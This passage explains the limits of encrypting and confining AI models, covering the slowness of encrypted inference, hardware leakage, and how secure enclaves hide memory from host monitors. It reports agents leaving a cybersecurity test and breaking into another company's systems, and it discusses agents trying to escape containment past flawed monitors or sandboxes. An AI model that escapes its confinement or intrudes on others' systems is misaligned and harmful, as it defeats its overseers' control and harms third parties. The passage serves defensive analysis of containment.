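Computing time is a serious obstacle. At ROSETTA's speed of 311 seconds per token, an encrypted model with 8 billion parameters would take more than eight hours to write a 100-token answer. A later proposal would use a quantum form of homomorphic encryption, whose secrecy doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute, but it would need a quantum computer large enough to run the model. Even perfect encryption protects only the mathematics, and the hardware can still leak information. During the Second World War, an American cipher machine that used a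 theoretically unbreakable method leaked its messages through radio signals.

An enclave provides much weaker confinement. It protects the program inside from the host, but it alone does not stop that program from using any network connection the approved software allows. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its tests after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems. Other developers' models have also acted outside their tests.

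Encrypted memory can make containment harder, because a host that can't read the memory can't watch for an agent trying to escape. The parties would need to put a monitor inside the enclave, along with a sandbox that blocks every connection except one controlled exit. Attestation can confirm that the monitor and sandbox loaded, but a flaw in either could still let the agent out.
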